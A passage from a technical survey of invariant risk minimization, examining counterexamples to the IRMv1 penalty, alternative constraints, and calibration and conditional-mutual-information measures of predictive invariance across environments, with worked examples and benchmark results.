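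The result is less impressive because of how the training settings were chosen. Kamath and colleagues report that the ERM networks had arbitrary settings, while for IRMv1 the original experiment tried many random settings and kept the network whose lowest accuracy across the training and test environments was highest. That choice used test labels, which nobody has for a new environment. One setting was $\lambda$, which stayed at 1 for the first 50 to 250 of about 500 training steps and then jumped to a value between 100 and 1,000,000.

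Kamath and colleagues then ran both methods 100 times with random settings, using the square loss. IRMv1 still had a much lower test loss than ERM, so the original advantage was real. But the IRMv1 network with the best value of the training objective did clearly worse at test than always predicting zero, so the good networks could not be identified from the training data. They knew of no principled way to choose $\lambda$, a general difficulty in training with penalties.

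### A predictor that depends on colour and has zero penalty

Arjovsky and colleagues knew that testing only linear classifiers might miss some non-invariant predictors. For example, a predictor that always outputs zero has zero penalty even where the average label isn't zero. They expected the risk term to rule that predictor out, but left open whether the two terms together rule out all the others. After changing only the error rates in the two-bit example, Kamath and colleagues found a non-invariant predictor that neither term rules out.

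One can see the gap by splitting the gradient up according to the model's output $z$. As before, $m_e(z)$ is the average label among examples with that output:

$$g_e=\sum_z P_e(z)\;z\;\big(z-m_e(z)\big)$$

If the output is the best prediction in environment $e$, every bracket is zero. But the penalty is zero whenever the weighted sum is zero, so a positive error at one output can cancel a negative error at another.

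In the counterexample, $X_1$ disagrees with the label with probability 0.1 in every environment. For $X_2$, the probability is 0.2 and 0.25 in the two training environments and 0.9 at test. Shape is now the better feature everywhere. The table gives the square-loss risks and the outputs for $X_1=1$ (for $X_1=-1$, both bits and the sign of the output flip). "Zero-gradient" is the predictor with the lowest training risk among those with zero penalty. IRMv1 approaches this predictor as $\lambda$ grows.

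| Predictor | Output, $X_2=1$ | Output, $X_2=-1$ | Risk, $\beta=0.2$ | Risk, $\beta=0.25$ | Risk at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.9375 | 0.4464 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Invariant, $0.8X_1$ | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Zero-gradient | 0.9557 | 0.2943 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The zero-gradient predictor depends more on colour than ERM does and has a higher test risk. The next table shows how this predictor gets a penalty of zero. The share is the proportion of examples in which the two bits agree or disagree. By symmetry, the cases with $X_1=-1$ contribute the same amounts as those with $X_1=1$, so the table combines them.

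| Environment | Bits | Share | Output | True average label | Error | Share × output × error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta=0.2$ | agree | 0.74 | 0.9557 | 0.946 | +0.010 | +0.0069 |
| $\beta=0.2$ | disagree | 0.26 | 0.2943 | 0.385 | −0.090 | −0.0069 |
| $\beta=0.25$ | agree | 0.70 | 0.9557 | 0.929 | +0.027 | +0.0182 |
| $\beta=0.25$ | disagree | 0.30 | 0.2943 | 0.500 | −0.206 | −0.0182 |

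When the bits disagree in the second environment, the prediction is off by 0.206. The penalty gives this large error little weight because the output is small and the case is less common, so a much smaller error in the opposite direction cancels it. A measure that compares the output with the true average separately at each output value, as calibration measures do, would reject this predictor.

This cancellation doesn't depend on the particular choice of 0.2 and 0.25. Kamath and colleagues give a short derivation, which they credit to Léon Bottou, one of the inventors of IRM. Write $f=w_1X_1+w_2X_2$, with $a=\mathbb{E}[X_1Y]=0.8$ and $b_e=\mathbb{E}[X_2Y]$, which is 0.6 and 0.5 in the training environments. Setting the gradient to zero gives

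$$w_1^2+w_2^2+2ab_e\,w_1w_2=a\,w_1+b_e\,w_2$$

Subtracting the equation for one environment from the equation for the other leaves $2a\,w_1w_2=w_2$. One possibility is $w_2=0$, which gives the two truly invariant predictors, with $w_1=0$ or $w_1=a$. The other is $w_1=1/(2a)=0.625$. In that case the terms with $b_e$ cancel, and what remains is

$$w_2^2=\frac12-\frac{1}{4a^2}=0.109$$

so $w_2$ is $+0.331$ or $-0.331$. The positive value gives the predictor in the tables. Since $b_e$ has dropped out, the penalty is zero for every value of $\beta$, and adding more training environments of this kind can't expose the problem. Training will also prefer this predictor to $0.8X_1$ whenever the average $\beta$ in the training environments is below about 0.29, because its risk is then lower.

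The extra solutions exist only if $a^2>\tfrac12$, which means that $X_1$ has an error rate below 0.1464 (or above 0.8536, where it is equally informative in reverse). In the original Colored MNIST the rate is 0.25, so there are no extra solutions, and IRMv1 correctly finds $0.5X_1$. The fault is a practical problem because it appears when the invariant feature is right more than about 85% of the time, and people usually want features that accurate.

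At $\lambda=0$, IRMv1 is the same as ERM and puts a weight of 0.246 on colour. Increasing $\lambda$ makes it worse here, because this weight rises towards 0.331.

The damage affects confidence but not accuracy, so it matters only to someone who acts on the predicted probabilities. ERM, the invariant predictor and the zero-gradient predictor all have the same sign as $X_1$, so each is right 90% of the time in every environment, including the test environment. The logistic loss has the same problem over a narrower range of shape error rates, those below about 0.077.

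The effect was weaker in real networks than the theory predicts. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on Colored MNIST with the new error rates, IRMv1 lost its advantage over ERM, and the two had about the same test loss. IRMv1 did worse than ERM only in some variants, most clearly when the network processed shape and colour separately and colour was the invariant feature.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) reports a related problem in text classification, where actors' names were inserted into the texts as a shortcut. Every $\lambda$ from 10 to 100 reduced reliance on the names compared with ERM. But at $\lambda = 100$, the effect of a name had reversed on positive examples, while the original effect remained on negative examples. A penalty with one number per environment cannot control the two classes separately.

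A network can also reach zero penalty by memorising its training data. If $f(X)=Y$ on every training example, each term $f(f-Y)$ is zero whatever features the network uses. More generally, for the half square loss the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$g_e^2=\big(\mathbb{E}[f(f-Y)]\big)^2\le 2\,R^e(f)\,\mathbb{E}[f^2]$$

so a low training risk forces a low penalty. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) proves a similar result and concludes that the constraint gives little protection against representations that use spurious features. Lin, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization*, show that IRM reduces to ERM when a deep model overfits, and they blame this for many of its failures with large networks. Measuring the penalty on examples held out from training would avoid this particular problem, since the network can't have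 memorised their labels.

### What sampling noise does to exact constraints

The calculations so far use exact probabilities. Real data give estimates, and small errors in those estimates matter a great deal if the constraint has to hold exactly. Kamath and colleagues took three environments with a shape error rate of 0.25 and colour error rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Minimising risk among the predictors with zero gradient correctly gives $0.5X_1$. To imitate the effect of sampling, they then shifted the shape rates to 0.245, 0.255 and 0.251, and the colour rates to 0.105, 0.195 and 0.302. Only the predictor that always outputs zero still met the constraint.

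The predictor $0.5X_1$ no longer qualifies because the best multiplier for $X_1$ now differs across environments. It is 0.51 in the first, 0.49 in the second and 0.498 in the third. Always predicting zero still qualifies because its gradient is zero for any data. Shifts of this size are expected with samples of about 7,500 images per environment. More data would make them smaller, but an exact constraint would still rule out $0.5X_1$.

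With a moderate $\lambda$, such noise has little effect on which predictor minimizes the objective. In the shifted environments the squared gradients of $0.5X_1$ add up to only 0.00005. The zero predictor has a total risk of 1.5, against 1.126 for $0.5X_1$, so it has the lower objective only once $\lambda$ exceeds about 7,300. (The threshold would be slightly higher for a slightly adjusted version of $0.5X_1$.) Kamath and colleagues computed the full solutions and also found that the exact and shifted environments gave similar predictors while $\lambda$ was small, but that as $\lambda$ grew, the shifted ones abruptly gave the zero predictor.

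Something similar happens in neural networks. Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, trained networks on Colored MNIST with a penalty weight of 10,000. IRMv1 had a logistic loss of 0.69 in both the training and test environments, which is the loss from giving each label a probability of one half. Noise may not be the only cause, since training can also get stuck near the zero predictor. Either way, the violation was low because the model's predictions did not depend on the input.

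### An alternative constraint

Huh and Baidya trace the counterexample to the step from all classifiers to linear ones. With square loss, full IRM requires $\mathbb{E}_e[Y\mid f]=f$ in every environment, where $\mathbb{E}_e$ is the average in environment $e$. The right side is the same function everywhere, so the left sides must agree with one another. The IRMv1 condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_e[fY]=\mathbb{E}_e[f^2]$$

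and here both sides can change with the environment. For the zero-gradient predictor, both sides equal 0.698 in the first training environment and 0.665 in the second. The equation holds in each environment, but nothing is constant across them.

They propose comparing the environments directly:

$$\mathbb{E}_{e}[fY]=\mathbb{E}_{e'}[fY]$$

The new constraint rules out the zero-gradient predictor, because 0.698 and 0.665 differ. For any predictor $w_1X_1+w_2X_2$ the two sides are $aw_1+b_ew_2$ and $aw_1+b_{e'}w_2$, which are equal only if $w_2=0$. Minimising the risk then gives $w_1=a$. So the constraint fully fixes the fault on the two-bit problems. It is also linear in the weights, so the problem has a single optimum and the starting point of training doesn't matter. For linear models in general, Huh and Baidya prove that the constraint removes every spurious feature if there are more environments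 than spurious features and the environments differ enough.

Their experiments on images mostly agree with this. One version of Colored MNIST had a shape error rate of 0.1 and colour error rates of 0 and 0.2 in training, which are in the range where IRMv1 has extra solutions. To avoid huge penalty weights, they used a method that keeps a running total of the remaining violation and adds it to the objective. The test loss was 0.73 for ERM, 0.47 for IRMv1 and 0.29 for the new constraint, compared with 0.24 for a network trained on data in which colour was uninformative. IRMv1 and the new constraint had almost the same accuracy, 91% and 90%, so the difference between them would not have been visible from accuracy alone.

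The new constraint, however, tests for a different kind of invariance. It follows from requiring that the average output among examples with the same label be equal across environments, which is a weak form of class-conditional invariance. Huh and Baidya say that their method needs the distributions of the labels and of the invariant features to stay the same across environments. In the pneumonia data, the distribution of the labels changes.

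The regression example from Arjovsky and colleagues fails both, and the constraint does harm there. In this example, $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise with variance 10 or 20, $X_1$ has the same variance as the noise, and a second input $X_2$ is $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. The right predictor is $f=X_1$, and its IRMv1 penalty is zero. But $\mathbb{E}[X_1Y]$ is 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second, so the new constraint rejects it. For a linear predictor $w_1X_1+w_2X_2$, the average of $fY$ is $10(w_1+2w_2)$ in the first environment and $20(w_1+2w_2)$ in the second. These are equal only if both are zero, so every linear predictor the constraint allows is uncorrelated with the label, and the best of them always outputs zero.

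The new constraint did not raise accuracy on photographs. Huh and Baidya tested it on two-class versions of two standard collections, including the wildlife-camera pictures of Beery and colleagues. Test accuracy with the constraint was 71% and 36%, compared with 75% and 39% for ERM. They suggest that the environments in these collections overlap too little for either method to work.

Another way to repair IRMv1 is to keep predictive invariance but test it with nonlinear classifiers as well as linear ones. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) gives each environment its own classifier, which need not be linear, and trains until no environment can lower its risk by changing its own classifier. When the output takes only a few values, it can be enough to add a few nonlinear functions to the IRMv1 test. Huh and Baidya argue that a limited set of such functions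 would not help, because both sides of each resulting equation could still vary between environments, and in general they are right. In the counterexample, however, one extra function is enough. If a small multiple of $f^3$ is added to $f$, instead of rescaling $f$, the derivative of the risk is $\mathbb{E}[f^3(f-Y)]$, which is 0.006 in the first training environment and 0.015 in the second. The errors at the two sizes of output no longer cancel, because cubing the output changes their relative weights. More distinct outputs require more functions, and the natural limit is to check the average label at every output separately.

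## Measuring violation by calibration in each environment

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match the true frequencies. For example, among patients to whom it gives a 90% chance of pneumonia, 90% should have pneumonia. To check calibration in each environment, we compare the prediction with the average label at every output value, which the IRMv1 penalty does not do. Wald and colleagues proposed calibration in every training environment as both a measure of invariance and a training goal.

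### From invariance to calibration

Let $q$ be the probability that a predictor gives to $Y=1$. In the two-bit example $q=(1+f)/2$, so an output of 0.7 means a probability of 0.85. Let

$$r_e(q)=P(Y=1\mid q,\,E=e)$$

be the true rate of positive labels among examples with that output in environment $e$. Plotted against $q$, this is the environment's *calibration curve*. The predictor is calibrated in $e$ if $r_e(q)=q$ for every $q$ that occurs there. Predictive invariance requires only that the curves of different environments agree wherever both have examples.

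A predictor is invariant exactly when its curves agree, meaning that a single function $g$ gives the true rate at each of its outputs in every environment. A predictor that is calibrated in every environment is therefore invariant, because all its curves lie on the diagonal. Replacing each output $q$ of an invariant predictor by $g(q)$ makes it calibrated in every environment. If $g$ gives several outputs the same value, they all had that true rate, so merging them preserves calibration.

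This correction never raises the squared error. With labels written as 0 and 1, the expected squared error at each output is the squared gap between $q$ and the true rate, plus label noise. Replacing $q$ with $g(q)$ removes the gap and leaves the noise unchanged. For example, the overconfident shape predictor $0.9X_1$ is invariant but badly calibrated, because it gives a probability of 0.95 when the true rate is 0.75 in both environments. Mapping 0.95 to 0.75, and 0.05 to 0.25, lowers its squared error from 0.2275 to 0.1875.

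No such correction exists for colour. The predictor $0.7X_2$ gives red images a probability of 0.85, while the true rates in the two environments are 0.9 and 0.8. The error is 0.05 in each, and no single probability can equal both rates.

A predictor can be calibrated in every environment after recalibration even if its representation is not invariant. For example, mapping every output of $0.7X_2$ to 0.5 gives a perfectly calibrated predictor but discards the colour. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, avoid this by requiring the recalibration map $g$ to be one-to-one when they infer that a representation is invariant. They also extend the result of Wald and colleagues to approximately calibrated predictors. If a suitably weighted squared calibration error is at most $\alpha$, no further adjustment of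 the output can lower the squared error in any environment by more than $2\sqrt{\alpha}$.

The calibration error also limits the IRMv1 gradient $g_e$. For the half square loss, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$g_e^2\le 4\,\mathbb{E}_e[f^2]\;\mathbb{E}_e\big[(q-r_e(q))^2\big]$$

so a nearly calibrated predictor always has a small penalty. The zero-gradient predictor shows that the reverse is false.

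### Computing the error

With real data few examples share exactly the same output, so most measures sort the outputs into bins. The most direct one compares the calibration curves of two environments:

$$G=\sum_b w_b\,(r_{e,b}-r_{e',b})^2$$

Here $r_{e,b}$ is the share of positive labels among examples from $e$ in bin $b$, and $w_b$ is the share of all examples in that bin. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (Yoshida and Naganuma, 2024) approximates predictive invariance similarly, as equal accuracy in each bin. For $0.7X_2$ the rates differ by 0.1 in both occupied bins, so $G=0.01$.

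*Expected calibration error* (ECE) compares each environment with the predictor's own claims. The *confidence* of a prediction is the probability it gives to the class it predicts, which is the larger of $q$ and $1-q$ for two classes. In each bin, ECE compares the average confidence with the accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE}_e=\sum_b\frac{n_{e,b}}{n_e}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_{e,b}-\mathrm{conf}_{e,b}\big|$$

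Here $n_{e,b}$ is the number of examples from environment $e$ in bin $b$, and $n_e$ is the total for $e$. For $0.7X_2$ this gives 0.05 in each environment.

Bins have hard edges, so ECE jumps when an output crosses from one to the next, which makes it awkward to minimise by gradient descent. Wald and colleagues therefore train with a smooth alternative, the *maximum mean calibration error* (MMCE). For $m$ examples from one environment,

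$$\mathrm{MMCE}_e=\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}(c_i-p_i)(c_j-p_j)\,k(p_i,p_j)$$

where $p_i$ is the confidence on example $i$ and $c_i$ is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. The kernel $k(p,p')=\exp(-2.5\,(p-p')^2)$ gives more weight to pairs with similar confidence. If a model is overconfident around some value, the differences $c_i-p_i$ there tend to be negative, and their products are positive on average. If it is calibrated, the differences average out to zero at every confidence level. Adding up the errors of all the training environments gives CLOvE, short for Calibration Loss Over Environments:

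$$r_{\mathrm{CLOvE}}=\sum_e \mathrm{MMCE}_e$$

The table gives exact values for the predictors discussed so far, with the IRMv1 penalty also summed over the two training environments. The last row is for Kamath and colleagues' counterexample, where shape is wrong 10% of the time and colour 20% or 25%.

| Predictor | Curve gap $G$ | ECE, first / second environment | CLOvE | IRMv1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
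| $0.5X_1$ | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $0.9X_1$ | 0 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| $0.7X_2$ | 0.010 | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0098 |
| ERM on both bits | 0.012 | 0.043 / 0.043 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero-gradient | 0.001 | 0.015 / 0.040 | 0.0007 | 0 |

CLOvE detects the zero-gradient predictor that IRMv1 misses, but only weakly, because its kernel is wide compared with the range of confidences. Even a pair with confidences 0.5 and 1 gets a weight of 0.54, so underconfidence at one level still largely cancels overconfidence at another. With square loss, the penalty weight $\lambda$ must exceed about 61 for the invariant predictor $0.8X_1$ to have a lower objective than the zero-gradient one.

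CLOvE can also miss miscalibration. Wald and colleagues state that it is zero only for a predictor that is calibrated in every environment, but their formula uses confidence and correctness, which mix positive and negative predictions. Suppose a model outputs 0.8 and 0.2 equally often. At one hospital the true rates are 0.9 and 0.3, so its positive predictions are right 90% of the time and its negative ones 70%. At another the rates are 0.7 and 0.1, and the two accuracies swap. Confidence and accuracy are both 80% at each hospital, so ECE and CLOvE are zero, although an output of 0.8 means a 90% chance of disease at one hospital and 70% at the other. Using $Y-q$ in place of $c-p$, and $q$ itself in the kernel, fixes this. The problem doesn't appear in the two-bit example because positive and negative labels are symmetric there.

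### Bins, small samples and constant outputs

Binning can make ECE too low. If a bin from 0.8 to 0.9 contains outputs of 0.81 with a true rate of 0.91, and equally many outputs of 0.89 with a true rate of 0.79, the average confidence and the average rate are both 0.85, so the bin adds nothing to ECE. Binning can also make the curve gap $G$ too high. If one hospital's outputs in that bin are mostly 0.81 and another's are mostly 0.89, their rates differ by up to 0.08 even if the model is perfectly calibrated. ECE avoids this second problem because it subtracts the average confidence within each environment.

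Narrower bins reduce both problems but leave fewer examples in each bin. ECE adds up absolute differences, so when the true error is zero, sampling noise can only push it upwards. For $0.5X_1$, which is perfectly calibrated, the expected ECE on 100 examples is about 0.035, or 70% of the colour predictor's true value of 0.05. With 10,000 examples it falls to about 0.0035, but spreading the same examples evenly over ten bins roughly triples it. An environment with few examples will therefore look less calibrated than a large one, even if the model is equally well calibrated in both.

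Modern networks make this worse because most of their confidences are close to 1, which leaves the other bins nearly empty. One remedy is to give each bin the same number of examples, though Yoshida and Naganuma found no significant difference when they tried this. *RoboJev* (2026) reports that a model for judging whether a robot has completed its task has an ECE of 0.032 in the familiar setting and 0.148 in unseen ones. Some of the bins are sparse and have wide confidence intervals, but the model clearly tends to understate the chance of success in the unseen settings.

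MMCE needs no bins, but it also has an upward bias in small samples. The pairs with $i=j$ contribute $(c_i-p_i)^2$, which is positive even for a calibrated model. On Colored MNIST, Wald and colleagues used batches of 512 examples per environment. At that size, the bias would give $0.8X_1$ a CLOvE of about 0.00035 in the counterexample, which is half the true value for the zero-gradient predictor. Leaving out the $i=j$ pairs and dividing by $m(m-1)$ would remove the bias.

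Like the IRMv1 penalty, all of these measures need held-out data, because a network that has memorised its training set scores perfectly on it. *Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger result for linear classifiers with many more input dimensions than training examples. In some such problems, any method that separates the training data perfectly with a margin produces a classifier that relies on the spurious features, even though a method that allows some training errors can find a nearly invariant one.

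When base rates are equal across environments, a constant output also scores perfectly, as it does on other measures of predictive invariance. Calibration does not reward telling examples apart, which forecasters call *sharpness*, so a user has to combine it with a measure of accuracy.

### How many environments a linear model needs

Calibration in the training environments is useful mainly if it implies calibration in new ones. Wald and colleagues prove that it does in a simplified setting. In every environment, the label $y$ is $+1$ with the same probability $\eta$ and $-1$ otherwise, and the stable features given $y$ follow the same Gaussian distribution, with mean $y\mu_s$ and covariance $\Sigma_s$. The $d$ spurious features have mean $y\mu_i$ and covariance $\Sigma_i$ in environment $i$. The classifier computes a weighted sum of all the features, adds a constant and converts the result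 into a probability.

According to the theorem, any classifier of this kind that is calibrated in more than $2d$ training environments "in general position" gives the spurious features zero weight. It is then also calibrated in every other environment of the same family.

The proof rests on a property of Gaussian distributions. Let $u$ be the weighted sum, with mean $\pm m_i$ (depending on the label) and variance $v_i$ in environment $i$. Bayes' rule gives the log odds of a positive label:

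$$\log\frac{P(Y=1\mid u)}{P(Y=-1\mid u)}=\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}+\frac{2m_i}{v_i}\,u$$

A classifier calibrated in all environments must have the same log odds at each $u$, so the ratio $m_i/v_i$ must be the same everywhere. Rescaling the weights makes the ratio 1. Writing $w$ for the weights on the spurious features and $w_s$ for those on the stable ones, $m_i=v_i$ becomes

$$w^\top\Sigma_i w-\mu_i^\top w=w_s^\top\mu_s-w_s^\top\Sigma_s w_s$$

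The right side doesn't depend on the environment, so the left side must also be constant. Each environment adds one equation in the same $d$ unknown weights and the unknown constant. General position means that the environments differ enough that $w=0$ is the only solution. Environments drawn at random from a continuous distribution satisfy this with probability one.

With one spurious feature, the theorem requires three environments, and an example shows why two may not be enough. Suppose the stable feature has mean $\pm1$ and variance 1 in every environment, while the spurious feature has mean $\pm1$ and variance 1 in the first environment and mean $\pm0.5$ and variance 0.5 in the second. Giving both features a weight of 1 makes $m=v=2$ in the first environment and $m=v=1.5$ in the second, so the classifier can be perfectly calibrated in both while using the spurious feature as much as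 the stable one. If the spurious feature has mean $\pm0.5$ and variance 1 in a third environment, $m/v$ is 0.75 and the classifier is miscalibrated there. If it instead has mean $\pm2$ and variance 2, $m/v$ is again 1 and the classifier can still be calibrated, because the three environments are not in general position.

The theorem requires the base rate $\eta$ to be the same in every environment, because the label causes the features here. The number of environments it requires is also a problem for images. The tumour data in the experiments below have four training hospitals, enough for the theorem to cover one spurious feature. A second theorem, for regression where some features cause the outcome and their distribution varies, also requires roughly as many environments as features.

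### Experiments on Colored MNIST

Wald and colleagues trained 300 networks on Colored MNIST with random settings, 100 each with ERM, IRMv1 and CLOvE. They computed each network's average ECE and IRMv1 penalty on held-out data from the training environments, then compared both with accuracy in the test environment. The correlation with accuracy was $-0.92$ for average ECE and $-0.59$ for the IRMv1 penalty. This is good evidence that ECE tracks reliance on colour across training methods, but it comes from one artificial problem with a single strong spurious feature and nearly equal base rates.

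They suggest using this to choose between models. The user first recalibrates each candidate, because a badly calibrated model may still be invariant. The user then discards models below some accuracy threshold and picks the remaining one with the lowest average ECE. Choosing by validation accuracy alone gave a network with 85.4% accuracy in the training environments and 11.0% in the test environment. With a threshold just below 75%, the proposed rule gave 65.0% accuracy in the test environment, but test accuracy fell sharply with a higher threshold. The best invariant classifier has an accuracy of 75%, a figure that a user with real data would not know when setting the threshold.

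CLOvE had mixed results as a training penalty. In the original environments, both CLOvE and IRMv1 found nearly invariant networks, and IRMv1 found more. To reproduce the IRMv1 failure in real networks, Wald and colleagues made colour the stable feature, with an error rate of 5%, and let the relation between shape and label vary. At test, the CLOvE network with the best training objective was close to the best invariant classifier, while the corresponding IRMv1 network was close to the faulty zero-gradient solution. When shape was the stable feature with a 5% error rate, CLOvE had trouble finding the invariant classifier because the networks misread digits about as often as the labels were wrong.

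In *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the selection rule on photographs. They saved 51 versions of each network during training and chose among them using only data from the training environments. Without an accuracy threshold, the untrained network had the lowest ECE in 94% of runs on OfficeHome, a collection of pictures of household objects. This is an example of the constant-output problem, because an untrained network spreads its probability almost evenly over the classes and is right about as often as those probabilities imply.

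They then kept only versions within half a percentage point of the best training-environment accuracy, and ranked these by a mixture of calibration error and log loss. Over 360 runs on two collections, calibration in the unseen environment improved slightly on average. Accuracy there rose by 0.21 points, with a 95% interval from $-0.06$ to $+0.50$, so it is unclear whether the rule improves accuracy. A strong correlation like the one on Colored MNIST would have suggested a larger gain, although versions of the same network with nearly equal accuracy differ less, which limits what selection can gain.

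### Recalibrating and fine-tuning on real data

For real data, Wald and colleagues used WILDS, a set of benchmarks with natural differences between environments. They started from trained models and applied three corrections. *Naive calibration* pools the validation data and fits an isotonic regression, the non-decreasing function of the output with the lowest squared error. *Robust calibration* instead minimises the squared error in the worst environment:

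$$\min_{z\ \text{non-decreasing}}\ \max_e\ \frac{1}{n_e}\sum_{i=1}^{n_e}\big(z(q_{e,i})-y_{e,i}\big)^2$$

The third correction trains a small new network on top of the model's last layers, with CLOvE as a penalty.

Robust calibration is meant to limit the worst miscalibration, but squared error also includes noise that no recalibration can remove. For $0.7X_2$, naive calibration leaves the probability at 0.85. The squared error is larger in the second environment because its colours are noisier, so robust calibration changes the probability to 0.8, which is ideal there. The ECE falls to zero in that environment but doubles to 0.10 in the first.

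The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over four runs. The FMoW task is to identify the type of building or land use in satellite images, and the score is accuracy in the worst region. The Camelyon17 task is to detect whether a tissue image contains a tumour, and the score is accuracy on images from an unseen hospital. The CivilComments task is to classify whether an online comment is toxic, and the score is average accuracy over groups of comments that mention different demographic identities. DeepCORAL matches the means and covariances of features across environments, and GroupDRO minimises the loss in the worst environment.

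| Dataset | Original training | Original | Naive | Robust | CLOvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | ERM | 32.6 | 33.1 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
| FMoW | DeepCORAL | 31.7 | 31.8 | 33.9 | 40.1 |
| FMoW | IRM | 31.3 | 31.8 | 34.4 | 42.2 |
| Camelyon17 | ERM | 66.7 | 71.2 | 71.2 | 75.8 |
| Camelyon17 | DeepCORAL | 72.4 | 76.0 | 76.8 | 80.0 |
| Camelyon17 | IRM | 70.9 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 74.0 |
| CivilComments | ERM | 63.7 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 80.4 |
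| CivilComments | IRM | 40.6 | 69.0 | 68.9 | 68.5 |
| CivilComments | GroupDRO | 71.7 | 76.2 | 78.5 | 80.1 |

CLOvE beats the original model in all nine rows, often by a lot. It is harder to tell how much of this gain is due to calibration *in each environment*, because naive calibration ignores the environments yet accounts for about 87% of CLOvE's average gain on CivilComments. With two classes, recalibration can change which outputs fall above 0.5, so a model with a badly placed threshold can become more accurate without using different features. On Camelyon17, robust calibration is hardly better than naive calibration, and the results vary widely between runs (the standard deviation for the original ERM model is 14.4 points).

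The FMoW results do not show how much CLOvE itself adds, although they look like stronger evidence because naive calibration does almost nothing there. The new layers also learn from labelled validation data that the original model never saw, and Wald and colleagues report no run that trains the same layers on the same data without the penalty. That data may also be closer in time to the test images, which date from 2016 to 2018. The training images date from 2002 to 2013, and one of FMoW's two validation sets comes from the years between, but Wald and colleagues do not specify which set they used. FMoW also has 62 classes, while the equivalence with invariance holds for two. *Class Distribution Shifts in Zero-Shot Learning* (2023) describes it as a result for binary predictors.

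They also changed the standard data splits so that validation sets covered several environments. On Camelyon17, the usual setup trains on three hospitals and validates on a fourth, while theirs uses all four for both, so their scores are not directly comparable with published ones. On a fourth dataset, where the task is to predict the wealth of places from satellite images, CLOvE doesn't apply because the target is a number. Robust calibration raised the ERM model's correlation with true wealth from 0.832 to 0.834, well within the variation between runs.

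Wald and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover only linear models and exact probabilities, and they treat them more as motivation for the method than as justification. They expect that failure cases exist. In a 2022 talk on this work, co-author Uri Shalit called the existing benchmarks flawed and listed as an open question whether calibration is "a red herring".

### Later work on calibration across environments

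Later studies have more often tested parts of the idea than repeated the WILDS experiments. Yoshida and Naganuma compared ERM with five variants of IRM, measuring invariance by the variance of ECE across environments. On three image collections, the variance averaged 13.4 for ERM, 31.1 for IRMv1 and 9.4 for a variant that also compresses the representation, while average test accuracy was similar for all methods (75% to 78%). IRMv1 was less consistently calibrated than ERM by this measure, but the differences between runs were large, and the measure itself is unreliable because it assumes that the model is overconfident everywhere. The predictor $0.7X_2$ is underconfident in one training environment and overconfident in the other by the same amount, so the variance between them is zero. ERM on both bits passes the test in the same way.

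The same cancellation hides errors in pooled data. In *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022) recalibrated an image classifier on pictures with 76 kinds and degrees of corruption. They used temperature scaling, which divides all the model's raw scores by one number before converting them into probabilities. Calibration looked good on the pooled pictures but was much worse on individual corruptions.

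Their alternative first fits a separate temperature for each environment. It then trains a linear regression to predict the temperature from the features of a single image, so it can also be applied to images from unknown environments. On microscope images of cells from unseen experiments, the average ECE of one network was 26.2% without recalibration, 13.8% with a single temperature and 5.3% with predicted temperatures. On the other two datasets, predicted temperatures improved ECE over a single temperature by about one percentage point or less for most networks. Changing the temperature never changes which class has the highest probability, so accuracy stays the same. The method may also work partly by recognising the environment from the image, in which case the improved calibration is weak evidence about whether the classifier relies on stable features.

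Recalibrating a model on known environments often removes only part of its calibration error on new ones. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) fitted temperatures on some subtypes of each class and tested them on other subtypes of the same classes. The ECE on unseen subtypes fell by 18% to 57%, depending on the dataset. In the dataset with the largest improvement, it was still 8.3%, about six times the 1.4% on seen subtypes. A more flexible method, which adjusts each class separately, gave the best calibration on seen subtypes and the worst on unseen ones.

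## Measuring violation by what the environment label adds, and finding environments when none are labelled

Binning works when a model outputs a single probability, but a representation of hundreds of numbers has no convenient bins. We can also check predictive invariance by testing whether knowing the environment helps predict the label when the representation is already known. If $Y\perp E\mid Z$, a doctor who knows $Z$ learns nothing more about a patient's chance of pneumonia from the name of the hospital. If the name does help, how much it helps is a measure of violation.

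### Conditional mutual information

The *conditional entropy* $H(Y\mid Z)$ is the average uncertainty about the label for someone who knows $Z$. In bits, it equals the lowest average log loss (to base 2) that any predictor using $Z$ can reach. *Conditional mutual information* is the further drop in uncertainty from learning the environment:

$$I(Y;E\mid Z)=H(Y\mid Z)-H(Y\mid Z,E)$$

It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when predictive invariance holds.

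In the two-bit example with equal amounts of data from both environments, colour disagrees with the label 15% of the time overall, which gives an entropy of 0.610 bits. Within the individual environments, the error rates are 10% and 20%, with entropies of 0.469 and 0.722 bits, which average 0.595. Knowing the environment therefore adds about 0.014 bits of information when predicting the label from colour. It adds none when predicting from shape, because the error rate is 25% in both environments.

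| Representation | $H(Y\mid Z)$ | $H(Y\mid Z,E)$ | $I(Y;E\mid Z)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ (shape) | 0.811 | 0.811 | 0 |
| $X_2$ (colour) | 0.610 | 0.595 | 0.014 |
| $(X_1,X_2)$ | 0.511 | 0.499 | 0.012 |
| $X_1X_2$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Zero-gradient predictor | 0.383 | 0.382 | 0.001 |

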